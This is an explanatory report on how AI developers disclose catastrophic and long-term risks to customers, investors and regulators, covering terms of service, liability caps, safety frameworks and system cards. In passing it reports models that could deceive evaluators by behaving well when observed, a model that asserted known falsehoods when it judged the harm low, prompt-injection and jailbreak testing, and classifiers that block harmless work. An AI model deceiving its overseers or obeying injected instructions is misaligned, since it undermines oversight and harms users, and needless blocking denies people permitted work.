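# What AI companies tell customers about catastrophic and long-term risks

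## Who is told what, and in which documents

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe its dangers in places such as adverts, terms of service, technical reports, regulatory filings and speeches. Each has its own audience and legal rules, and a company may describe the same technology quite differently in each. Several firms that sell AI systems to the public have warned that such systems could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control.

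Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot Claude, applied on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public for the first time. US law requires a prospectus for such a sale, and the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) directs prospective investors to a section on risk that begins on page 26. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but customers can subscribe to Claude without reading that warning. The full wording, which appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company and ties it to systems that lack proper safeguards.

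Anyone can read Anthropic's filing, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The contrast therefore does not show that Anthropic hid anything from its customers. It remains an open question whether a company must show such a warning to the people who use its product, and what follows when the warning conflicts with the sales pitch.

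### Catastrophic, existential and long-term harm

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or injury, or of very large damage. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance through a dictatorship that no later generation could remove. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage could be catastrophic by California's definition, but it would not be existential because humanity would recover.

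Long-term harm is a looser term for damage that builds up over years. For example, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" (quoted by Nolan). Such harm might end as badly as any sudden disaster, but it would still fall outside California's definition, which depends on one identifiable incident.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common concerns are that a model could contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone build a biological weapon, by automating or strengthening cyberattacks on critical systems, or by speeding up AI research itself, so that abilities grow faster than anyone can check them. Some developers also plan for models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale, or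 behave well under observation while pursuing other aims.

Product warnings usually cover everyday harms: wrong answers, leaks of private information, and distress. These harms fall mainly on the user or someone close by, and a careful user can often reduce them by checking an answer or keeping a secret out of the chat. ("Everyday" describes how the harm arises. It can still be grave, and distress can end in a death.) Catastrophic harm would fall mostly on people who had no part in the transaction. Warning labels are meant to change the buyer's behaviour, so they suit this kind of danger poorly, partly because a subscriber cannot prevent a stranger's attack by using Claude more carefully.

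Two terms in the EU's AI Act are easy to confuse. A "high-risk" system is one with a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or assisting the police. "Systemic risk" refers to dangers that come from a model's general abilities, which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the categories also differ in timing, since a model may pose systemic risk during training, before anyone has put it to use. A company that tells customers its product is not "high-risk" under the Act has therefore not told them whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

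### The channels and their readers

| Channel | Main readers | Voluntary or required in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts and product pages | People and businesses deciding what to buy | Voluntary, but claims must be truthful |
| Terms of service and on-screen notices | Users and business customers | Mostly the company's choice |
| System cards | Researchers, journalists, technical buyers | Voluntary at first; California now requires much of the content |
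| Safety frameworks | Governments, researchers, the company's own staff | Voluntary from 2023; California now requires one from large developers |
| Reports to regulators | State officials | Required, and largely confidential |
| Securities filings | Investors | Required of companies that sell shares to the public |
| Executives' speeches and essays | The general public, lawmakers | Voluntary |

Companies don't have to advertise, but if they do, they must tell the truth and have evidence for their claims, according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to federal advertising rules for small businesses. Every state also has consumer protection laws. Customers receive terms of service at or after purchase. Companies write these as contracts, largely to limit their liability. On-screen notices are short lines near the text box that warn of mistakes. Many people never see either.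 For example, a bank that builds an assistant on another firm's model is a downstream customer of that firm, and the bank's own clients may see only the bank's terms.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe that model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework covers the company's conduct across all its models. The developer names an ability it would regard as dangerous, tests each new model for it, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold. OpenAI, for example, sets one threshold at the point where a model could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It commits not to release a model above that threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

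Companies began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen of them agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The frameworks cover quite different things. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, wrote its framework around malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, much of which is ordinary product harm.

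Developers can also change these promises. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic moved away from an earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The newer version separates what the whole industry would need to do from what Anthropic plans to do, because Anthropic reasoned that the overall risk depends on several developers. A customer who relied on the older promise would have had to follow the revisions to know it had changed.

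Even a voluntary document can have legal consequences. US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, so a company can be negligent even if it followed common practice. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not equipping the tug with a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. They argue that a court could similarly hold an AI developer to published safety standards that no statute imposes. The argument is plausible, but such liability would help people only after an injury and would not require a developer to tell customers anything beforehand.

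California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, made part of this voluntary practice law (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which they can include in a system card. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers still write most of these disclosures themselves, and Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) singles this out as a weakness. California also sets no safety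 standard that a model must meet before release.

Reports to regulators have the fewest readers. A frontier developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. The legislature exempted both kinds of report from the state's public records law, so customers cannot obtain them through a records request.

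Securities filings, by contrast, are compulsory and public. Any company going public has to describe the risks to investors, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, in passages that lawyers call risk factors. Ervine (2026), in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, gives risk factors two purposes: to describe what makes an investment speculative, and to protect the company against lawsuits. The second purpose gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of, so a frightening risk factor is weaker evidence of what managers expect than it may look. In February 2026, Ervine made a quick search of existing filings and found companies warning that AI might affect human rights, privacy or jobs and so damage their reputations, but she found nothing about extinction. Although disclosure is compulsory, Anthropic states on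 the cover page of its prospectus, in the standard wording, that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Executives speak to the widest audience and choose their own words. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Three months earlier, his company, Anthropic, had urged a global pause in development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). A subscriber who follows the news may therefore have heard more about catastrophe than one who reads the terms in full.

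### False statements, misleading omissions and puffery

Whether a gap between two of these channels breaks the law depends on the kind of gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, set out the main American test for consumers in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). Under this test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The FTC need not show that anyone was deceived. It restated the test in an enforcement policy (FTC, 2016).

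Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, advertises that an outside laboratory tested its chatbot for the ability to help with biological weapons, when no laboratory did. That is a false statement, and the only difficulty would be proving the facts.

Suppose Larkspur truthfully advertises that its model refused every dangerous request in the company's own tests, but leaves out that outside testers got past the refusals within a day. This is a misleading omission because, without that fact, the claim deceives readers. Larkspur would be harder to challenge if it had said nothing about refusals. The FTC accepts that "not all omissions are deceptive", even where the information would benefit consumers, and it ties the duty to disclose to the claims the seller makes.

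If Larkspur advertises only that its chatbot writes good letters, the wording of the 1983 statement favours its case for not mentioning weapons. A critic could argue that every sale implies the product is fit for its purpose, and that the FTC treats safety as important to buyers. Larkspur would answer that the chatbot does write good letters. Its case weakens as soon as it advertises safety, so the rule is hardest on companies that market themselves as careful. Anthropic is one such company, and Ortutay observes that it seeks business customers by emphasising safety.

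Puffery is praise too vague to be proved false. If Larkspur calls its product "the world's most thoughtful assistant", few buyers will rely on this as a fact, and the FTC generally leaves such boasts alone. Context also matters. The FTC refused to excuse a seller who had called a television aerial an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to other exaggerated claims in the same advert. The word "safe" may be too vague to test on its own, but "safe for children" or "passed independent safety tests" gives a court something to check. Opinions get similar latitude if the speaker honestly holds them, which matters for executives who estimate the probability of disaster.

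A company also cannot rely on an accurate document to correct a misleading one. The FTC judges an advert by its overall impression, and warns that fine print, or accurate text under a false headline, may not correct a misleading claim. A system card that discloses the risks on a separate web page therefore might not excuse a deceptive advert. It could still help, since the Commission also considers whether consumers could find the missing information elsewhere.

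### What "material" means to a consumer and to an investor

Information is material to a consumer if it is likely to affect which product they choose or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims and information about health, safety or cost are material. For investors, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably regard it as significantly changing the total mix of information available. For events that may never happen, the Court weighed the probability against the size of the effect.

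That weighing makes even unlikely disasters relevant to shareholders. If Larkspur is worth $200 billion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company, the expected loss is $2 billion. Insurance may not cover such an accident. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to pay for a catastrophic AI incident.

The investor's test, however, measures damage to the business. Ervine asks, half in jest, who could sue after an extinction. The disasters that matter most in a lawsuit over a prospectus are those that courts and stock markets would survive, including accidents at a competitor that lead to regulation of the whole industry. A prospectus could therefore meet investors' legal needs while containing little information for the public about how many people might die.

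A subscriber who learns that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe cannot escape the danger by switching to another chatbot, so a seller can argue that the information is not material, meaning that it would not change the purchase. Some buyers might still refuse to fund the technology, or might choose the company they thought most careful. Where the FTC cannot presume materiality, it accepts evidence such as a reliable consumer survey, or proof that a product with the advertised feature costs more than a comparable one without it. A company that charged extra for its reputation for safety would be providing the second kind of evidence.

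## What a buyer reads: adverts, product pages, terms and on-screen notices

A chatbot subscriber and a bank that builds an assistant on the same model buy much the same technology under different contracts. They may see adverts and product pages first, but companies revise these often and seldom date them. Terms of service and usage policies are dated and bind the buyer, so they are a more reliable record of what a company tells its customers. In these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treat weapons and cyberattacks mainly as prohibited uses.

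### What the subscriber accepts

Someone who opens a ChatGPT account in the United States accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1. Near the top, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Further down, it warns that output may be wrong or offensive, tells users to check it, and forbids them to use it to make important decisions about another person, for example on credit or employment. OpenAI does not mention weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control or extinction anywhere in the document.

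OpenAI's terms link to its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20 and which every user agrees to follow. OpenAI bans the use of its services to develop, obtain or use weapons, including "CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) weapons, though it doesn't explain the abbreviation. It also bans malicious cyber activity, and the automation of high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as critical infrastructure. The policies link to OpenAI's principles for working with national security agencies, where OpenAI warns of a long-term political danger, saying that "putting powerful AI in the hands of any government risks concentrating power". Neither the terms nor the usage policies mention extinction.

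A subscriber can learn little about a model's dangers from a list of prohibited uses. They can infer from OpenAI's ban on weapons that the company thinks somebody might try to violate it, but not whether the model could help such a person or how often the safeguards would stop them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that the company cuts off people who appear to be planning violence. This is evidence about enforcement, but not about the model's abilities.

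Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are dated October 8, 2025, and the version current in October 2026 has the same date, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in an archive of companies' terms. Anthropic describes AI models as "still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety" and warns that detailed answers can look right and be wrong. It also cautions that actions Claude takes for the user, such as operating software, may not "operate as you intended". This is the closest that its warnings about relying on Claude come to describing loss of control, but the wording is broad enough to cover a wrongly deleted file as well as more serious failures.

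Anthropic covers weapons in a separate usage policy. According to BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), which draws on reporting by The Verge, the company revised that policy in August 2025 to name biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. The revised policy also barred customers from using Claude to find or exploit software vulnerabilities, create malware or build tools to take websites offline.

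Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified December 17, 2024) is more general. It bans content that helps terrorism, spreads malware or disrupts infrastructure, along with instructions for making illegal or regulated substances. It does not name biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although its bans on terrorism and violence would surely cover them. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

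The newest clauses deal with agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for whatever their agents do and share on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight that suits the task "and its potential consequences", including setting limits and reviewing what the agent has done.

SpaceX's AI division, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), goes further in the terms for its chatbot, Grok. Its consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27, list browsing, running code, sending messages, changing files and dealing with financial institutions among the things Grok may do by itself. SpaceXSI promises nothing about the accuracy, safety or legality of these actions and makes users solely responsible for safeguards, testing and monitoring. It accepts users from the age of 13 with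 a parent's permission, so under these terms a family could have that responsibility for a teenager's account. Meta took a similar approach with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it had bought. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that the new terms make people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

### What the bank accepts

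A bank that builds its assistant on Claude agrees to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect on June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. The bank must decide whether Claude's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. It must also notify its users that factual statements may be false, incomplete or out of date and need checking. A line about possible mistakes under the bank's chat box may be there simply to meet this requirement. The clause does not require the bank to tell users anything about weapons or loss of control.

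Other developers require notices about where content came from. OpenAI's service terms, updated in November, require businesses that use its tool for creating synthetic voices to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. SpaceXSI may require a similar label on Grok's output. These notices protect people from error and impersonation.

Some business contracts also make the customer responsible for its end users' conduct. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses make the customer liable for everything its end users do, and require it to hold them to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as the customer's own contract does. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement likewise makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through the customer's own applications. Under such terms, a bank would be responsible for what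 its clients do through its application, even if they had never heard of the developer.

OpenAI and SpaceXSI both warrant to business customers, but not to individual subscribers, that the service will work materially as its documentation describes. If it does not, SpaceXSI may choose either to fix the fault or to let the customer leave with a refund of unused fees. The warranty therefore covers a safeguard only if the documentation describes it. A salesperson's assurance that the model is safe would be much harder to enforce.

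### Who pays when something goes wrong

These contracts allocate risk through four kinds of clause. A disclaimer of warranty, usually the phrase "as is", means the company does not promise that the service will suit the customer's purpose. An exclusion of consequential damages removes claims for knock-on losses such as missed profits. A cap limits how much the customer can recover on any remaining claims. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages.

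None of this is unique to AI. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* records that type of exclusion on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks (83%). Companies that pose no danger of disaster use the same language, so including such a clause does not amount to admitting that a product might cause one.

The caps on liability to individuals are low. Anthropic limits its total liability to what the user paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater, and explains that it prints this part in capitals so that people will see it. OpenAI uses twelve months and the same $100 minimum. After a full year of a $20-a-month subscription, the cap would be $120 at Anthropic and $240 at OpenAI. Someone on a free plan could recover up to $100 from either company, however large the loss.

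Anthropic's consumers agree to cover claims against the company that relate to their use of Claude. This indemnity applies to lawful use as well as misuse. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, while SpaceXSI asks for one from everyone who uses Grok.

For a business, the cap follows its spending. Suppose the bank pays Anthropic $40,000 a month and has done so for at least a year. Under the Anthropic contract the most it can recover is its fees for the previous 12 months:

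12 × $40,000 = $480,000

If its assistant then misdirects payments and an arbitrator accepts $6 million as the bank's direct loss, Anthropic owes at most $480,000, or 8%, and the bank bears at least $5.52 million. A bank that had signed up two months earlier at the same price could recover no more than $80,000. If the damage reached $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic damage under California's law, $480,000 would cover about five cents in every $100. The cap rises with the customer's bill, regardless of how much access the customer has given the model or how much damage the model could do.

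Now suppose that a client of the bank breaks Anthropic's usage policy by using the assistant to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The hospital sues Anthropic and wins $30 million. Under the same contract, the bank must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment, because the cap does not apply to indemnities. The bank would be excused only to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract. The $30 million would be more than 60 times the most the bank could claim from Anthropic for a failure on Anthropic's part.

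Anthropic also gives an uncapped indemnity against claims that authorised use of Claude infringed someone's intellectual property, and OpenAI makes its business customers a similar promise. Lawyers and insurers know how to price the risk of a copyright suit. Neither company gives its standard business customers an equivalent promise for physical harm.

The hospital never accepted any of these terms, so no cap limits what it can claim from the developer. Most victims of a catastrophe would be in the same position. The contracts would affect only who bears the cost afterwards, and a bank can pay an indemnity only up to what it has, which a catastrophe could quickly exhaust.

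OpenAI's terms send most consumer disputes to arbitration and bar class actions, even if a failure hurts many subscribers at once. A new user can opt out of arbitration within 30 days. When 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50. Ten thousand such claimants would need at least 200 arbitrations.

### What resellers pass on

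Businesses often get models through another company's platform, but their contract may still be with the developer. When Anthropic began offering Claude through Google's cloud, its terms formed an agreement between Anthropic and the buyer (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic's promises and exclusions therefore still applied to customers on Google's platform.

Databricks, a data platform, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation, printed on November 7, 2025. It restricts the automation of high-stakes "decisions" without human review. OpenAI changed "decisions" to "actions" in the version that took effect a year later, and specified that these include decisions, transactions and submissions. Anyone who read only the older copy would miss this change, which could be important for a bank whose agent files forms or moves money.

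The US government got better terms than the bank. OpenAI sells to federal agencies through the reseller Carahsoft under an amended agreement, which the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved on April 30, 2026. The amended agreement removes the customer's indemnity and does not apply the cap to death or injury caused by the licensor's negligence. These changes probably reflect general government purchasing practice, since federal law restricts open-ended indemnities by its agencies. Still, they show that a large enough customer can change the clauses that matter most in an accident.

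| Contract | Cap on what the customer can recover | Exceptions written into the cap | Does the customer indemnify the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers, January 2026 | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None specific | Businesses and organisations only |
| Anthropic, consumers, October 2025 | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None specific | Yes |
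| OpenAI, businesses, May 2025 | 12 months' payments | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, unpaid bills | Yes, for breaches and for its own applications and content |
| Anthropic, businesses, June 2025 | 12 months' fees | Indemnities | Yes, for prohibited use and for data it supplies |
| OpenAI, US government, April 2026 | 12 months' payments | As for businesses, plus fraud and negligent death or injury | No |

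None of these limits apply where the law forbids them. OpenAI has since reissued its standard business agreement, dated January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* reports that the cap is still based on twelve months of spending.

### Safety as a selling point

The same companies that disclaim responsibility for their products also describe them, or themselves, as safe. OpenAI writes in its usage policies, "We build with safety first", and describes its products as maximising helpfulness and freedom "while ensuring safety". Anthropic calls itself "an AI safety and research company" in its consumer contract. Meta opened its *Acceptable Use Policy* page for Llama 3, an older model, with a commitment to promoting "safe and fair use".

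Most of this would be hard to prove false. "Safety first" is close to puffery, and Meta's sentence is about how other people use its tools. Anthropic's description is more factual, because anyone can check whether the company does safety research, but it contains no promise about how Claude will behave. OpenAI's "ensuring safety" is the strongest claim, though a court would have to decide what kind of safety a reasonable reader would take it to mean. Several states put questions like this to the courts in 2026.

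The claims around these slogans are easier to test. Under its "safety first" heading, OpenAI lists monitoring, content moderation tools, a way to report misuse, and publication of what its systems can and cannot do, all of which a customer could check. These measures are useful, but they mostly address ordinary misuse and are probably little evidence about catastrophic risk.

Business buyers get a different kind of assurance, about data security. Anthropic directs security, legal and procurement teams to its certifications and audit reports, including "SOC 2 Type II" reports. For these, an outside accountant examines whether a company's controls on matters such as security and confidentiality worked over a period of months. OpenAI offers business customers a copy of its latest security audit once a year on written request. These reports matter to a bank, which has to protect its clients'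 data. But a company could pass such an audit and still sell a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, so a procurement team can't treat a clean audit as evidence that the model is safe in other ways.

OpenAI comes closest to telling customers about severe danger in a rule that forbids them to train rival models on its output. It gives as a reason that capable models need "safeguards proportionate to the risks they pose", and explains that copying can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. This implies that some of what the model can do would be dangerous without protection. OpenAI does not name those risks in the passage, and the rule also protects its business, so a customer would have to read the clause carefully to take it as a warning.

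### Whether customers are the right audience

A developer could reply that customers are the wrong people to warn, because one customer's careful use doesn't prevent an attack by someone else. A disaster may also come from a model that nobody has bought yet. A notice about extinction beside the text box might distract people from the notice about mistakes, which they can act on. Some people would read the extinction notice as a boast about the product's power. On this view, developers should warn governments and outside researchers, who can demand tests or delay a release.

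Some product warnings exist to protect something other than the user, contrary to the argument's assumption. Pesticide labels in the United States include instructions meant to protect farm workers, bees and rivers, and federal law requires buyers to follow them. This makes sense because whoever sprays the chemical controls where it goes. The case for warning AI customers likewise depends on how much control those customers have.

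Businesses control quite a lot, and their contracts with AI companies assume that they do. OpenAI requires oversight that fits an agent's potential consequences, and a bank cannot judge what oversight is fitting without knowing how badly the agent might behave. Customers can sometimes adjust the safeguards too. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (version of May 14, 2024) allowed developers using the API to lower the model's safety settings only where this was necessary and appropriate for their use. Google kept the right to review applications with weaker settings. An AI company that gives customers such duties is poorly placed to argue that they have no use for information about severe risks.

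The point about future models is also less persuasive for businesses than it first appears, because a new model can arrive under an existing contract. OpenAI may update its services during a business agreement. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to give notice that it is ending the agreement. The customer has a similar right if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures. It has no such right if an update makes the service more capable, although that change is more likely to raise catastrophic risk. Anthropic's business customers can end their contracts at any time by giving notice.

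Companies can also restrict the use of models that are not ready. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally limits preview products to evaluation and testing and forbids commercial use, but it exempts a list of models on Google's agent platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. A business that reads "preview" as a caution would need to check that list to see whether the restrictions apply to the model it wants to use.

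A bank that knew more could prefer a supplier whose contract is easy to leave, or one that accepts liability beyond the cap for gross negligence, as OpenAI does. It could let the agent read accounts but not move money, or require an employee to approve every transfer above $10,000. It could ask its insurer whether the policy covers harm done by an AI agent, though Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. It might also join other banks in negotiating for some of what the federal government obtained, or in pressing regulators to require the same tests of every developer.

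Checking a developer's safety claims directly is harder. OpenAI bans both "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get round its safeguards, but it lets customers evaluate and benchmark its models. The usage policies do not define where evaluation ends and safety testing begins. OpenAI has good reason for such a rule, since an attacker could claim to be a tester, but a cautious bank would want written permission before trying to make its own assistant misbehave.

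The individual subscriber has fewer options. They can cancel, move to another company, refuse to give an agent their bank details, or write to a legislator. Cancelling a $20-a-month subscription costs the developer $240 a year and barely changes the danger to the customer. A warning about extinction would therefore be useful to subscribers mostly as citizens, and only if they noticed it, which is far from certain. The developer's objection is fairly strong here, but much weaker for a business that connects a model to payments, power supplies or medical equipment, where a failure would harm people who never chose the product. Such a business needs to know what the model did in tests when it had comparable access and how often its safeguards failed. Developers publish some such evidence in their system cards.

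## System cards: the risk report published with a model

Unlike the usage policies, system cards state whether the models could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both conclude that theirs could, at least without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

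System cards for frontier models can now be as long as a book. They grew out of "model cards", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. A model card was meant to explain, in a page or two, what a model was for and how its accuracy varied between groups of people.

### What a card contains

Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages, most of them in seven parts:

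| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, harmful behaviour by the model itself | 31 |
| Cyberattacks and the safeguards against them | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | 18 |
| Agents: misuse, and attacks that hijack them | 13 |
| Alignment: whether the model behaves as its developer intends | 49 |
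| Model welfare: whether the model might have interests of its own | 27 |
| Performance at coding, science, office work and other tasks | 40 |

Performance gets more space than the part on catastrophic risk, although the cyber and alignment parts also bear on severe harm.

A customer has to know which version Anthropic tested to read a result correctly. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Testers also use a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which better shows what the model could do if every protection failed. Results also depend on the product in which the model is used. Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but it did better on the claude.ai website,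 where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions. A bank that builds its own assistant writes its own instructions, so it would not automatically get that improvement.

For such a bank, the most useful pages are probably those on agents. Anthropic tests whether a model obeys prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file for an agent to read. It reports the results separately for coding, operating a computer and browsing the web. Mythos 5.1 resisted these attacks better than any earlier Anthropic model on an outside benchmark, but it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

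Cards contain much less about how developers build their models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the June release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the models' parameter counts, architecture, training data, and training methods as undisclosed.

### From a test result to a release

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its model for complex projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one for everyday work. OpenAI had set the threshold for its highest cyberattack rating, Critical, before it released GPT-6 Astra in September. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

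Staff then run tests matched to the thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology, for Critical in cybersecurity, and for High in "AI self-improvement", meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that last threshold if its effect is roughly that of giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

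From the results OpenAI assigns a level in each category. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews system cards at length, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusions. Set beside the levels that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6, an earlier 2026 model, they show a rise in two categories:

| Category | GPT-5.6 models | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Critical | Critical |
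| Biological and chemical | High | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | High |

The levels determine the safeguards. OpenAI reported applying its strongest safeguards yet, both against misuse by people and against unauthorised actions by the models. It also strengthened its defences against distillation, training a rival model on another model's answers. Both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers the jailbreak problem only partly solved.

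OpenAI then put both models on sale, so a Critical rating does not mean the company considers a product too dangerous to sell. The rating describes what the model can do, while the decision to release it depends on how much risk OpenAI thinks remains with safeguards in place. The remaining risk is harder for a customer to check than the model's abilities, because a safeguard that held in every test may still fail against an attacker who has more time than the testers did.

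Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, shows how much judgement goes into a rating. In one exercise, participants used Mythos 5.2 on a demanding task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earths task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, or 120 hours at eight hours a day. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 working days.

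The graders scored the plans much lower for feasibility, and no report has received more than 3 out of 10. Anthropic also found that the model often overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic's next biological threshold, CB-2, is the point at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what score would have led to the opposite decision. He has good reason to ask, because the time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, and a reader can't tell how much further it would have to rise to change Anthropic's decision.

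Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the same month, OpenAI gave Astra a High rating for self-improvement, and he praised the company for admitting this. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so the ratings cannot show which model is more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August records that the company also revised its own thresholds over the summer, both for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

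Companies sometimes leave a risk rating unchanged when a test result reaches the range that should cause concern. In a test of running influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had raised them before it saw the score.

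Releasing Claude 5.2 in two forms is a safeguard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its protections. This caution also inconveniences ordinary customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it chose a wide safety margin and acknowledged that its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, would block some harmless work.

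### The card beside the launch announcement

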